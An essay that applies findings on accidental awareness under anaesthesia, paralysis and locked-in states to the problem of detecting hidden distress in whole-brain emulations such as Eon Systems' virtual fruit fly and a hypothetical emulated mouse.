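# Detecting hidden distress in brain emulations: what anaesthesia and pain assessment can teach

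## Brain emulations and awareness that does not show

Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia occurs when a patient is conscious during an operation they were meant to sleep through. If the patient has also had a drug that paralyses the muscles, nobody in the room may notice. Donna Penner, a Canadian aged 44, had a laparoscopy, an examination of the abdomen through a few small incisions, in a Manitoba hospital in 2008. In the BBC's *Waking up under the surgeon's knife*, she describes waking before the first cut, hearing the surgeon ask for a scalpel and then feeling the incision. The anaesthetic had failed but the paralysing drug had worked, and she could not open her eyes, speak or even produce tears. During the operation, which took about an hour and a half, she managed to twitch one foot three times, and each time someone put a hand on it to still it. She could hear from the monitor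 that her pulse was climbing, and it reached 148 beats a minute. By her account, nobody acted on either sign. Her memory later showed that she had been awake, because she repeated to the surgeon the remarks he had made about her appendix and other organs, and he confirmed them.

A whole-brain emulation (emulation, for short) is software that copies the structure and activity of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce what that brain does. An emulation might run without producing any behaviour from which an observer could read its state, such as speech, movement of a simulated body or a reply to a message. Such a silent emulation might have no experience, or it might be aware but unable to show it, as Penner was. Anaesthetists and pain specialists have spent decades looking for patients in that position, so their methods are a natural starting point for anyone who has to check an emulation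 or judge a claim that one is not suffering. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods on an emulation, so statements here about what they would reveal in one are inferences from patients, unless attributed to a named source.

### What researchers have emulated so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent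 one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

This difference matters a good deal for detecting distress, though that is an inference and not a claim made by Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report leaves consciousness aside. A simulation could print a complaint of pain without any of the brain processes that produce such complaints in people. A clinical test that measures brain activity would then have nothing relevant to measure. Such tests might work on software only if it has copied the brain's activity as well as its output.

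So far, only emulations of small animals come close to the definition. Researchers have connected models of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated body and environment, and the result reproduces basic behaviours. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a paper on the moral claims of artificial minds, describes this work as recent, imperfect and limited to a narrow range of the worm's behaviours.

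In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fruit fly's brain driving a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the replica cannot form memories. In September, the Janelia research campus, with Google and other partners, released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon released demonstrations of it playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had been trained on a single track and could not play others.

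Mineault also explains that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of a connection or the electrical properties of the individual cell. Modellers have to guess these, fit them or take them from the literature. In the simplest working model of the fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same parameters, and one constant, found by trial and error, converts the number of connections into their strength.

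Researchers have densely reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 120,000 of the roughly 70 million neurons in the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues judged in autumn 2025 that comprehensive emulation of a mouse or a human was still at the proof-of-concept stage. Human-scale simulations had run on supercomputers, but as feasibility tests with much simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues add that most models still omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling (by dopamine, for example) that changes how whole circuits respond. If neuromodulators contribute to distress, most current models leave out part of what produces it.

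### The three parts of general anaesthesia

Penner's case was possible because general anaesthesia combines several treatments. One drug removes consciousness. Propofol, a common choice, strengthens the action of a brain chemical that damps down neural activity. Other drugs relieve pain, or more exactly limit the body's response to injury. Neuromuscular blocking drugs interrupt the signal from the motor nerves to the muscles, so that the surgeon can work on a relaxed abdomen and the anaesthetist can insert a breathing tube. The review *General Anesthesia* lists absence of recall as a further aim, but anaesthetists seldom need a separate drug for it because most anaesthetics impair memory at doses too low to remove consciousness.

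Each part of anaesthesia has its own dose, time course and ways of failing. A spinal injection can abolish pain while the patient stays awake and talks. Neuromuscular blocking drugs paralyse the patient but, as Odor (2026) writes in *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, they do not affect consciousness, only the means by which others observe it. The Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), a study of awareness reports from hospitals in the United Kingdom and Ireland, collected many cases in which one part was working without another. Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo describe one in *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, a chapter of the audit's report. The anaesthetist gave the paralysing drug first by mistake, and the patient remembered hearing "oh dear that was muscle relaxant" while unable to move or speak and afraid of dying. In another case, staff left the anaesthetic gas off after moving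 an elderly patient into theatre, and surgery began while the patient was still paralysed.

Anaesthetists in the United Kingdom use a neuromuscular block in 46% of general anaesthetics, yet 107 of the 110 reports that NAP5 classed as certain or probable awareness came from patients who had received one. This is partly because an unparalysed patient who wakes will usually move, and the anaesthetist can then deepen the anaesthetic. The NAP5 figure may also overstate the difference between the two groups, because it counted only patients who came forward. A prospective Swedish study of 11,785 patients, which Pandit and colleagues cite, found awareness in 0.18% of those who had a block and 0.1% of those who did not.

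### Responsiveness, consciousness, memory, nociception and distress

"Under" and "awake" are too coarse for such cases. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, use three terms that anaesthesia researchers have widely adopted. Responsiveness is overt behavioural reaction, consciousness is subjective experience of any kind, and connectedness is experience of the outside world.

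A NAP5 patient who woke in the recovery room after ear, nose and throat surgery was conscious but unresponsive. The neuromuscular block had only partly worn off, and the patient could dimly see people moving and talking nearby but could neither speak nor move. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes what responding to a command requires. A person has to perceive the command, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working motor pathway. A failure at any of these steps produces the same stillness, so an observer cannot tell from the stillness which step failed. An emulation that does not answer a message could likewise have failed at any of them.

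The elderly patient whose gas was off had connected consciousness, meaning that the patient experienced events in the room. The patient heard voices, felt the cut and felt the knee open "like a flower". In disconnected consciousness, experience continues but has little or nothing to do with the surroundings, as in a dream. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves the cortex active, often produces it. Chauhan and Khan cite a study in which every participant who came round from ketamine reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to the setting, while nobody did after propofol or xenon. However, *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* found that healthy men made unresponsive with propofol or the sedative dexmedetomidine had disconnected experiences about as often as people in non-rapid-eye-movement sleep, with much the same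 content. Dose may explain the disagreement, since the drug levels in that experiment corresponded to moderate sedation.

Real cases can be hard to classify. One young NAP5 patient sat up during minor surgery and tried to grab the surgeon. When questioned in the recovery room, he reported a dream in which he sat up in the operating theatre. Everyone could see him move, and his experience matched the movement, but he thought he had dreamed it.

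The study of propofol and dexmedetomidine concludes that disconnected experience, such as dreaming, is no problem for surgical anaesthesia as long as the patient stays unaware of the surroundings and of the body. That standard would be too lenient for an emulation. If someone has cut its inputs, or never connected them, any experience it has is disconnected by definition, but it can still be distressing, as a nightmare is. A test that detects only awareness of the outside world could miss that distress.

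Patients can also be aware during surgery without remembering it later. Anaesthetists can keep the paralysing drug out of one arm and ask the patient during surgery to squeeze a hand. Odor reports that almost all patients who squeeze later remember nothing of it. A patient who says afterwards "I slept through it" is therefore reporting a lack of memory, which is weaker evidence of being unaware than it sounds. The same would hold if an operator restored an emulation from an earlier saved state and then questioned it, since it could not remember anything that happened between the save and the restore.

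Nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, can occur without felt pain. When a surgeon cuts into a fully anaesthetised patient, pulse and blood pressure may rise through reflexes that do not require consciousness. Pandit and colleagues therefore call such signs unreliable. They can also be absent when a patient is aware. The elderly patient was in agony when staff noticed high blood pressure at the incision and turned the gas back on, but most aware patients show no such sign. A review of 271 published cases of awareness found a fast pulse in only 20%, high blood pressure in 18% and movement in 14%. Among 61 legal claims, the shares were 7%, 15% and 1.5%. On these figures, Penner's pulse of 148 was an exception. By inference, activity in an emulation's copied pain pathways would show that it is processing a harmful signal but not whether it feels anything, and a lack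 of activity there would not rule out distress.

Distress is any unpleasant experience, whether or not it is painful. A NAP5 patient who received the paralysing drug suxamethonium before any anaesthetic was afraid of dying from a stroke, although the record mentions no pain. The anaesthetist noticed the error and immediately said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it". The patient found this very reassuring and had few lasting effects. Another patient felt both pain and paralysis during abdominal surgery but did not worry much about the paralysis because they knew it was part of the procedure. Among NAP5 patients who had received a paralysing drug, 51% described distress at the time, rising to 61% of those who felt paralysed and 77% of those who felt both paralysed and in pain. More than twice as many patients reported paralysis alone (59) as pain alone (26).

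These percentages are probably too high, because they come from people who chose to report. But the Swedish study points the same way, though its numbers are small. Of the 14 patients who were aware under a block, 11 had pain, anxiety or later psychological symptoms, while none of the four who were aware without one had anxiety or later symptoms. Pandit and colleagues even suggest that the main purpose of general anaesthesia is to make total paralysis bearable, because other methods can deal with the pain. If they are right, an emulation of a person running with its outputs disconnected, and with no explanation of why it cannot act, could be in distress without any harmful stimulus in its input, and an operator who checked only for pain would miss it.

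### Two questions to keep apart

When people began running the fly map in games, one Reddit user suggested that they were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Whether an emulation can experience anything at all is a separate question from whether it is in distress now, and philosophers dispute the first question for software of every kind. The Reddit user assumed that the virtual fly could have experiences. If Mineault is right that it cannot, then it cannot be in distress.

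With patients the first question hardly comes up. Penner was conscious before the operation and nobody doubted that she could be so again, so the only thing to find out was her state at the time. Clinical methods grew up under that assumption, and researchers check them against people who can say, before or afterwards, what they felt. The relation between the two questions can be put as a product:

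P(distress now) = P(can experience) × P(distress now, given that it can experience)

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor gives the first factor 0.2 and the second 0.5, so the probability of distress is 0.10. A negative result on a good clinical test might lower the second factor to 0.1, which would reduce the probability of distress to 0.02. A positive result might raise the second factor to 0.9, which would increase the probability to 0.18. However many tests come back positive, the probability cannot exceed 0.2 unless the assessor also raises the first factor.

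A clinical test cannot distinguish an emulation that suffers from one that merely runs the processes that accompany suffering in people. The test measures behaviour or brain activity, and a faithful emulation would reproduce both whether or not it felt anything. Theories that tie consciousness to a particular pattern of brain activity allow a partial exception. Under these theories, a test showing that the emulation lacks the pattern would be evidence that it cannot experience anything, at least in its present form. That conclusion would depend on the theory as much as on the test.

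Work on the second question need not wait until the first is settled. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out that useful emulations are not imminent, and that for now nobody has an incentive to discount their interests. An operator who already depends on a silent emulation will have that incentive and will also be the person interpreting the test.

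## Finding out why an emulation is silent

Patients can be unresponsive for different reasons. Some cannot move, and some can neither move nor sense what is around them. Others cannot understand a request or carry it out, and others have no experience at all. A patient may also be aware at the time but forget it, and so be unable to report it afterwards. Any of these could apply to an emulation, and an operator needs to know which one does before treating silence as evidence. An emulation whose output is blocked will be silent whether or not it is in distress, so its silence should not change the operator's estimate of how likely distress is.

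### Curare and blocked output

Curare, a South American arrow poison, was the first neuromuscular blocking drug in Western medicine. In 1844, the French physiologist Claude Bernard showed in frogs that it relaxes the muscles but only appears to anaesthetise. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Doctor says relax* quotes his conclusion: "The animal feels, but cannot show it".

The British Parliament later wrote this into law. Section 4 of the Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 provided that curare did not count as an anaesthetic, so an experimenter could not meet the Act's rules on anaesthesia by paralysing the animal. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* repealed the older law but extended its principle to all neuromuscular blocking drugs. Section 17 forbade anyone to use one "instead of an anaesthetic", or to use one without express permission in both the experimenter's licence and the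 project's. In 2012, *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* replaced that section and dropped the flat ban. Experimenters must now combine the drug with the level of anaesthesia or pain relief set by the project licence, and the minister may license the drug only if the work cannot achieve its purpose without it.

Seventy years after the 1876 Act, doctors still disagreed about whether curare sedated people. According to The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, some clinicians in the 1940s believed it did, and operated on paralysed patients under local anaesthetic or none. Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist, decided to find out by having colleagues paralyse him while he was awake. They agreed that he would speak for as long as he could and then signal with whatever muscles still worked.

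The infusion of d-tubocurarine, a purified extract of curare, began at 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946. By 2:20 Smith could not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he could no longer breathe unaided or open his eyes, but he still answered questions correctly and could feel pain when his colleagues tested for it. Over the next twenty minutes he lost all remaining voluntary movement. His colleagues put in a breathing tube at 2:45 and gave the first dose of an antidote at 2:51. By six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise normal. The group published the result in 1947 as "The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine".

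Smith stayed awake throughout, while his colleagues lost one means of communicating with him after another. His answers show that he was awake in the early stages. For the period when he could not signal, the evidence is his memory and the EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) that his colleagues made to confirm he was awake. Thirty years later he still recalled choking, a feeling of drowning, and a panic so strong that he felt almost psychotic.

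Later volunteers have had experiences similar to Smith's. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a review of such experiments, describes a 2015 study in which ten anaesthesia professionals were paralysed with two drugs in turn. Suxamethonium made them feel profoundly heavy, while rocuronium felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. An observer would have seen the same stillness in both cases. Anxiety was common, and one volunteer expected to die despite knowing exactly what was happening.

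### Locked-in syndrome and Guillain–Barré syndrome

Disease can block output as completely as curare does. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the front of the pons, a part of the brainstem, cuts almost all the nerve fibres that control movement. The damage usually spares the nerve that drives blinking and vertical eye movements, which patients can use to communicate fully (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, 2020). In some patients that nerve fails too, and no detectable movement remains. Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that these patients are still conscious.

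Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome can block input as well. The disease attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In extreme cases it paralyses the whole body, including the face and eyes, and interrupts much of the sensory input to the brain. Patients may even lose their brainstem reflexes and appear brain-dead. Yet brain scans show no damage, and the EEG is that of a waking person or only slightly slower. While they can still communicate, many patients report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations. Most of those who recover are confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

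Ketamine can block signals from both the surroundings and the body for the length of an operation, but patients often dream under it. Bayne and colleagues call the experiences it can induce during that time "vivid and sometimes terrifying".

### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues ask whether consciousness could survive as an island of awareness, their term for a stream of experience that is not shaped by sensory input from the body or the outside world and cannot be expressed in movement. Patients with covert awareness show no sign of it in their behaviour, but they may still hear, so a doctor can ask them to imagine something and look for a change in brain activity. Such a request could not reach an island of awareness, so anyone looking for an island would have to examine the brain's internal activity directly.

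Patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome come close to being true islands, but their nerves can recover. Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates. One is a whole brain kept alive outside the body. In 2019, researchers restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death. They saw no organised activity across the brain, but their solution contained a substance that suppresses neural firing. Another candidate is the cerebral organoid, a small structure grown from stem cells that resembles parts of a developing brain and has never had contact with the world.

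The remaining candidate is a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to treat severe epilepsy but left in the skull. It keeps its blood supply, and the patient's other hemisphere is plainly conscious. Little is known about activity in the disconnected half, but experiments on smaller pieces of isolated cortex give some indication. Pieces of about 10 by 6 millimetres produced only sporadic events, while pieces of about 30 by 20 millimetres developed a slow rhythm of about one cycle per second, like that of dreamless sleep. The likely reason is that the pieces no longer received stimulation from the thalamus and other deep structures.

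Whether such tissue could be conscious depends on what those deep structures do. They may only put the cortex into a state that allows consciousness, in which case an artificial stimulus might replace them. Or their activity may be part of consciousness itself, in which case no isolated hemisphere could be conscious. Similarly, an emulation of the cortex alone, with a steady artificial stimulus in place of the deep structures, might have experiences on the first view but not on the second.

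Bayne and colleagues note that most theories locate consciousness in the brain alone and therefore allow for islands of awareness. Some philosophers deny that such islands are possible, because they hold that the physical basis of consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings. On their view, an emulation without inputs or outputs could not suffer, but an operator who assumed this would be relying on a minority position.

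An emulation running with no inputs or outputs would resemble a hemisphere surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain. Surgeons cannot reconnect the hemisphere, but the emulation is isolated by design, and a programmer can add an output or record from any of its neurons.

### Brain injury, absence of experience and forgetting

Patients in a vegetative state after a brain injury wake and sleep but show no behavioural sign of consciousness. About 15% of them can change their brain activity when asked. Bayne and colleagues suspect that some patients who fail this test are conscious, because injuries often damage the attention and thinking needed to follow the request, as well as movement and the senses. An emulation with poorly modelled circuits for attention or language might fail in the same way, even if its inputs and outputs work.

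Some patients are silent because they are having no experience, as in dreamless sleep or under a deep anaesthetic. An emulation may also be silent because it is aware and comfortable but has nothing to respond to, so an operator who finds no other cause of silence cannot assume that it is having no experience.

Forgetting does not stop anyone from reporting an episode of distress at the time, but it can prevent the later report that would have revealed it. This can happen after severe Guillain–Barré syndrome as well as after surgery.

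### How design choices silence an emulation

The table matches each cause to an emulation design that would produce it. The matches are inferences from the clinical cases.

| Why nothing shows | Clinical case | Emulation design |
|---|---|---|
| Output blocked | Curare, complete locked-in syndrome | Brain model without a body, or with too few output neurons connected |
| Input and output blocked | Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, ketamine | Brain model with neither senses nor a body |
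| Output at the wrong speed | No close equivalent | Model running much faster or slower than its observers |
| Unable to understand or respond | Brain injury | Missing or poorly fitted circuits, or part of a brain only |
| No experience | Dreamless sleep, deep anaesthesia | Part of a brain that cannot support experience, or any emulation if software cannot |
| Forgotten afterwards | Memory loss after severe illness or anaesthesia | Operator resets the state after each run |

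Unlike a patient, an emulation may run too fast or too slowly for an observer to notice its distress. In the announcement *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon Systems' chief executive, Andregg (2026), expects that uploaded brains could run faster than real time. At a thousand times normal speed, ten minutes of experience would take 0.6 seconds, so an operator would not see a struggle that lasted the full ten minutes. At a thousandth of normal speed, a one-second flinch would take almost 17 minutes and might look like no movement at all.

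Leaving out a body also removes the signals it sends to the brain, and the effect may not be neutral. Smith's worst distress came from being unable to breathe. A copied brain would presumably include the neurons that detect a shortage of air, and these would receive whatever value a programmer had set, perhaps only by default. A wrong value might make the emulation feel that it was suffocating, with no way to show it.

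### The path from brain to movement in Eon's fly

The virtual fruit fly that Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026 has a body, but its movements are a poor guide to its state. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the parts connect. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

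When virtual dust settles on the fly, for example, the program activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Their activity spreads through the brain model to a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Eon's program reads the activity of these neurons and passes the result to a controller, which moves the forelegs of a simulated body with 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

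Other behaviours work in much the same way. Two types of descending neuron steer, another sets the walking speed, and a motor neuron for the mouthparts starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, so the demonstration leaves out most of the commands that its brain can send, including those for escape. In the model without a body, when Eon's team activated the neurons that detect an approaching object, the neurons that trigger escape became active too. But the team had not yet given the body an escape behaviour. If those neurons fired during the demonstration, the fly would not flee, and an observer might think it was untroubled.

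The body can also mislead in the other direction. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model already contains the walking and grooming and the brain model only switches them on, so even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour. The foundation calls the movements hard-coded, while Eon describes controllers trained to imitate real flies. Either way, the brain model does not compute the individual steps.

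The neuroscientist Bingni Brunton and her team made a similar point with what they call a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, they connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. If training can make a fly's body walk using a worm's wiring, lifelike walking is weak evidence that the brain controlling the body is working properly.

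Eon acknowledges many of the gaps. Besides memory, the model largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal, which change how a real fly responds. The emulated fly's vision has little influence on its behaviour. Andregg writes that the team could not trace the actual motor neurons because the scan behind the model did not include the body. Janelia Research Campus' newer map of a male fly, the *Male CNS Connectome*, includes the nerve cord, so a successor model could include much of the missing path. Andregg also writes that nobody knows what, if anything, the emulated fly feels, but that Eon takes the possibility seriously.

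Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by comparing its internal activity with the living animal's, especially when the animal is not performing a task. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, another critique, suggests checking whether the model showed a known pattern of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing. Both proposals are about how accurate the copy is, but an assessor looking for distress would need the same recordings. The assessor should also check where the recordings come from. In Eon's video, according to Carboncopies Foundation, the glowing neural activity came from a separate model of the visual system, not the one that controlled the body.

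### An emulated mouse in pain

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Suppose a laboratory uses such an emulation, without a body or spinal cord, to test painkillers. For ten seconds of mouse time, a program feeds in the signals the brain would receive if the left hind paw were touching a painfully hot surface, then restores the state saved before the run. A live mouse would pull its paw away and lick it. The emulation does nothing anyone can see, and the laboratory reports that it is not suffering.

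The law would probably not settle the matter, because the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* defines a protected animal in terms of living vertebrates, and an emulated mouse seems to fall outside that definition. The emulation's silence does not support the laboratory's report either. The reflex that pulls back a paw runs through the spinal cord, which the emulation lacks, and it cannot lick because it has no tongue.

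An assessor can first check the program's settings, then recordings of past runs, and start a new run only if those don't explain the silence, because each run with the painful input might hurt the emulation again. None of these checks can prove that the emulation has no experience.

1. Which outputs has the laboratory connected? Here there are none, so silence is no evidence either way. If there were working outputs for movements that a hurt mouse normally makes, their silence would begin to count.

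2. How fast does the emulation run, and how long did anyone watch? At a thousandth of normal speed, the ten seconds of painful input would take two hours and 47 minutes. Someone who watched for five minutes would have seen less than a third of a second of mouse time.

3. What happens to its state after a run? Because the program restores the earlier state, the mouse cannot learn to avoid anything associated with the heat. Its calm at the start of the next run is no evidence about the last one, and the reset does not undo any distress that it felt. Only recordings made during the run can help.

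4. Which parts of the brain does the model contain? If it is only a cortex, its capacity for experience depends on the unsettled role of the deep structures. If it lacks the chemical signals that control arousal, it may be unable to respond normally.

5. Did the signals from the paw arrive? If the recordings show no change where they should enter the brain or at later relays, this input is probably not causing distress, though the emulation might be having some other unpleasant experience. If activity does spread through the pain pathways, that establishes nociception but not felt pain.

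6. Did the neurons that command movement respond? If their activity rises with the heat and not without it, the brain is producing commands that have nowhere to go, as Smith's did. Unconscious processes can also produce such commands, so the finding would justify stopping the input and investigating further, but it would not prove suffering. A lack of commands would not prove comfort, since frightened mice often freeze.

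7. Does the emulation respond to something harmless? The laboratory could feed in the smell of food and compare the resulting activity with recordings from live mice. If the emulation does not respond to that either, it may be unable to respond to anything, and its failure to react to the heat is uninformative. If it responds normally to food, and the heat signals arrive but produce none of the activity seen in a hurt mouse, the laboratory has its first real evidence that the heat is not causing distress.

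## What patients recall of surgery when asked afterwards

Patients silenced by a paralysing drug can speak again once it wears off, so the usual way to find accidental awareness is to ask them afterwards. Most researchers use the Brice interview, a short set of questions first published in 1970. Sebel, Bowdle and colleagues (2004), in *The Incidence of Awareness During Anesthesia*, asked each patient about:

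1. the last thing they remembered before going to sleep
2. the first thing they remembered on waking
3. anything they remembered in between
4. any dreams during the operation
5. the worst thing about the operation

WFSA, the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, gives another wording that merges the third and fourth questions and adds one about the next worst thing.

The first two answers show where the gap in the patient's memory begins and ends, which makes it easier to tell a memory of surgery from one of the anaesthetic room or the recovery ward. No question suggests that the patient might have been awake. This matters because people partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and a question can add details to it. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, cite an experiment in which people watched a film of a car crash. Asked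 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, people estimated higher speeds than when the verb was "hit", and wrongly recalled seeing broken glass.

Researchers then have to judge whether the memories patients report are from the surgery. Sebel and colleagues counted a memory as awareness if staff confirmed the event or the investigators were convinced the memory was real. One heart patient remembered hearing that a doctor had forgotten to connect a catheter to its bag and that the floor was covered in urine. Staff can check a detail like that, but a vague memory of voices could come from the recovery room.

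### Why interviewers ask more than once

The Swedish study of 11,785 patients, Sandin, Enlund and colleagues' *Awareness during anaesthesia* (2000), included interviews before patients left the recovery unit, after 1–3 days and after 7–14 days. It found 18 cases of awareness. According to Pandit, Wang and Andrade, six emerged at the first interview, seven at the second and five at the third. Sandin and colleagues calculate that interviewing patients only in the recovery unit would have found 11 cases at most. Sebel and colleagues interviewed patients in the recovery room and again at least a week after surgery, and 14 of their 25 cases emerged only at the second interview.

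Pandit and colleagues suggest why patients may recall waking during surgery only later. These patients regain consciousness at least twice, and the second time, in recovery, makes more sense and is easier to remember. As that memory fades, the earlier one becomes easier to retrieve, and repeated questions may help. A reminder can also help. One of Sebel's patients, who had heard something being screwed into his head, recognised the sound when staff later removed a pressure monitor from his skull.

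Reports of dreams follow the opposite pattern, falling from about 6% of Sebel's patients in the recovery room to about 3% at the later interview.

### How the method of asking changes the count

For a year from June 2012, NAP5 collected every new report of awareness from coordinators covering public hospitals across the United Kingdom and Ireland. It did not question patients, and 95% of the reports were spontaneous. A panel judged 141 to be certain, probable or possible cases, a rate of about 1 in 19,600 general anaesthetics. Studies using structured interviews usually find 1 or 2 cases per 1,000.

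Mashour, Kent and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall*, compared two methods in the same patients. A routine quality check on the day after surgery, which covered only problems with the anaesthetic, found about one case of awareness in 6,300. A single Brice interview about a month later found one in 990. Differences between patients can't explain the gap, but the extra month could have contributed to it.

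The newest figure comes from the VITAL trial, which compared propofol infusion with inhaled anaesthetics in patients aged 50 or over at 49 British hospitals. *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery* (Jhanji, Booth and colleagues, August 2026) reports two certain or probable cases among about 2,500 patients. Both were in the propofol group, but two cases are too few to show that propofol carries more risk.

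| Study | How patients were asked | Awareness found |
|---|---|---|
| Sandin and colleagues | Three interviews over two weeks | 1 in 655 |
| Sebel and colleagues | Two interviews, the second after at least a week | 1 in 783 |
| Mashour and colleagues | One interview after a month | 1 in 992 |
| Jhanji and colleagues | Interviews on days 3 and 30 | About 1 in 1,250 |
| Mashour and colleagues | General question on day 1 | About 1 in 6,300 |
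| NAP5 | Not asked | 1 in 19,600 |

A larger American trial, *Trajectories of Recovery after Intravenous propofol versus inhaled VolatilE anaesthesia (THRIVE)* (2025), plans to enrol 13,000 patients, and its main safety measure is awareness with recall. It began recruiting in September 2023 and does not appear to have published results yet.

Odor uses concentric circles to explain why the rates vary. Most patients are never aware and form the outermost ring. Inside it are those who wake but remember nothing, then those who remember only when asked, and at the centre the few who volunteer an account. Spontaneous reports identify only the patients at the centre. Interviews also identify those who remember when asked, but neither method identifies those who have forgotten.

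Some patients also remember but do not report it. In an earlier study of 46 aware patients, 85% had told somebody, but only half had told hospital staff, and a third of those who spoke up met with scepticism. One NAP5 patient delayed reporting for fear of ridicule. Patients reported a quarter of NAP5's certain, probable or possible cases a year or more after the operation, often when preparing for another one.

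Interviews may also count too many cases. The methods chapter of NAP5's report disputes that the Brice interview is a gold standard, because researchers often don't report how they confirmed the answers, and nobody knows whether the questions ever create false memories. The chapter suggests that an interview study would have accepted some reports that NAP5's panel rejected. The rate also depends on how a case is defined. Sebel and colleagues' rate would have nearly tripled if they had included their 46 possible cases.

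False positives probably don't explain most of the twentyfold difference, because Sebel and colleagues excluded doubtful cases and still found a rate above 1 in 1,000. An operator who waited for emulations to complain might therefore miss most of the distress they would report if asked directly, even if they were able to complain.

### What patients found worst

Of the distressed NAP5 patients, 67% gave paralysis as the main reason, while only 11% complained of pain without paralysis. Two believed at the time that they were dead. Jaideep Pandit, who led the audit, said in HospiMedica's *Neuromuscular Blockade Masks Anesthetic Awareness* (2014) that paralysis is terrifying and that most people have never experienced it.

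One patient's account resembles what an emulation without a body might report. The patient felt no pain and, when asked directly, denied having felt paralysed, but was severely distressed at "being alive only in the head". The patient likened it to being in a crypt, with only the brain and ears still working. The patient had a psychotic episode after the operation and developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

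Distress during surgery was closely linked to later harm, such as flashbacks, nightmares and a fear of hospitals. Of 70 patients who were distressed at the time, 55 (79%) had moderate or severe longer-term harm, compared with 2 of 68 (3%) who were not. The link may look stronger than it is, because the panel usually judged distress and harm from the same report, and patients with flashbacks may remember the original event as worse. Pandit and colleagues found no clear relation between distress and how long the episode seemed to last. Most episodes were short, so an emulation's distress could be serious even if it lasted only a minute or two.

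How researchers find their patients affects these figures too. Sandin compares five studies in *Awareness 1960*, a review of work up to 2001. Late symptoms affected 84% of patients in a study of legal claims but only 21% in his own study, which had interviewed everyone. Patients who sue are more likely to have suffered badly. But Sandin's figure covered only the first three weeks, by which time all the affected patients said they had recovered. Sebel and colleagues cite a follow-up two years later in which nearly half of the aware patients had PTSD. A patient's calm answer soon after surgery is therefore weak evidence that the awareness did no harm.

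### Ventilated patients in emergency and intensive care

Doctors in emergency departments often paralyse patients to insert a breathing tube and then keep them on a ventilator under light sedation. Pappal, Roberts and colleagues (*The ED-AWARENESS Study*, 2021) interviewed 383 such patients at a hospital in St Louis once they could breathe for themselves. The Brice questions were not enough on their own, because lightly sedated patients are expected to remember things and to benefit from doing so. The researchers therefore added questions from a tool for intensive care patients and looked specifically for memories of being awake and unable to move.

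Twenty-seven patients described such a memory. Three experts compared each account with the drug records and accepted ten (2.6% of all the patients), seven of them as definite. These ten patients averaged 13.4 on a scale of perceived threat from 0 to 21, compared with 8.5 for the other patients.

Fuller, Pappal and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness with Paralysis among Critically Ill Emergency Department Patients*, found that 13 of 388 patients (3.4%) at three hospitals had been aware while paralysed. The rate was 5.5% among those who received rocuronium, a long-acting paralysing drug, and 0.6% among the rest. A study at another hospital found a higher rate, 66 of 886 (7.4%), but no link with rocuronium.

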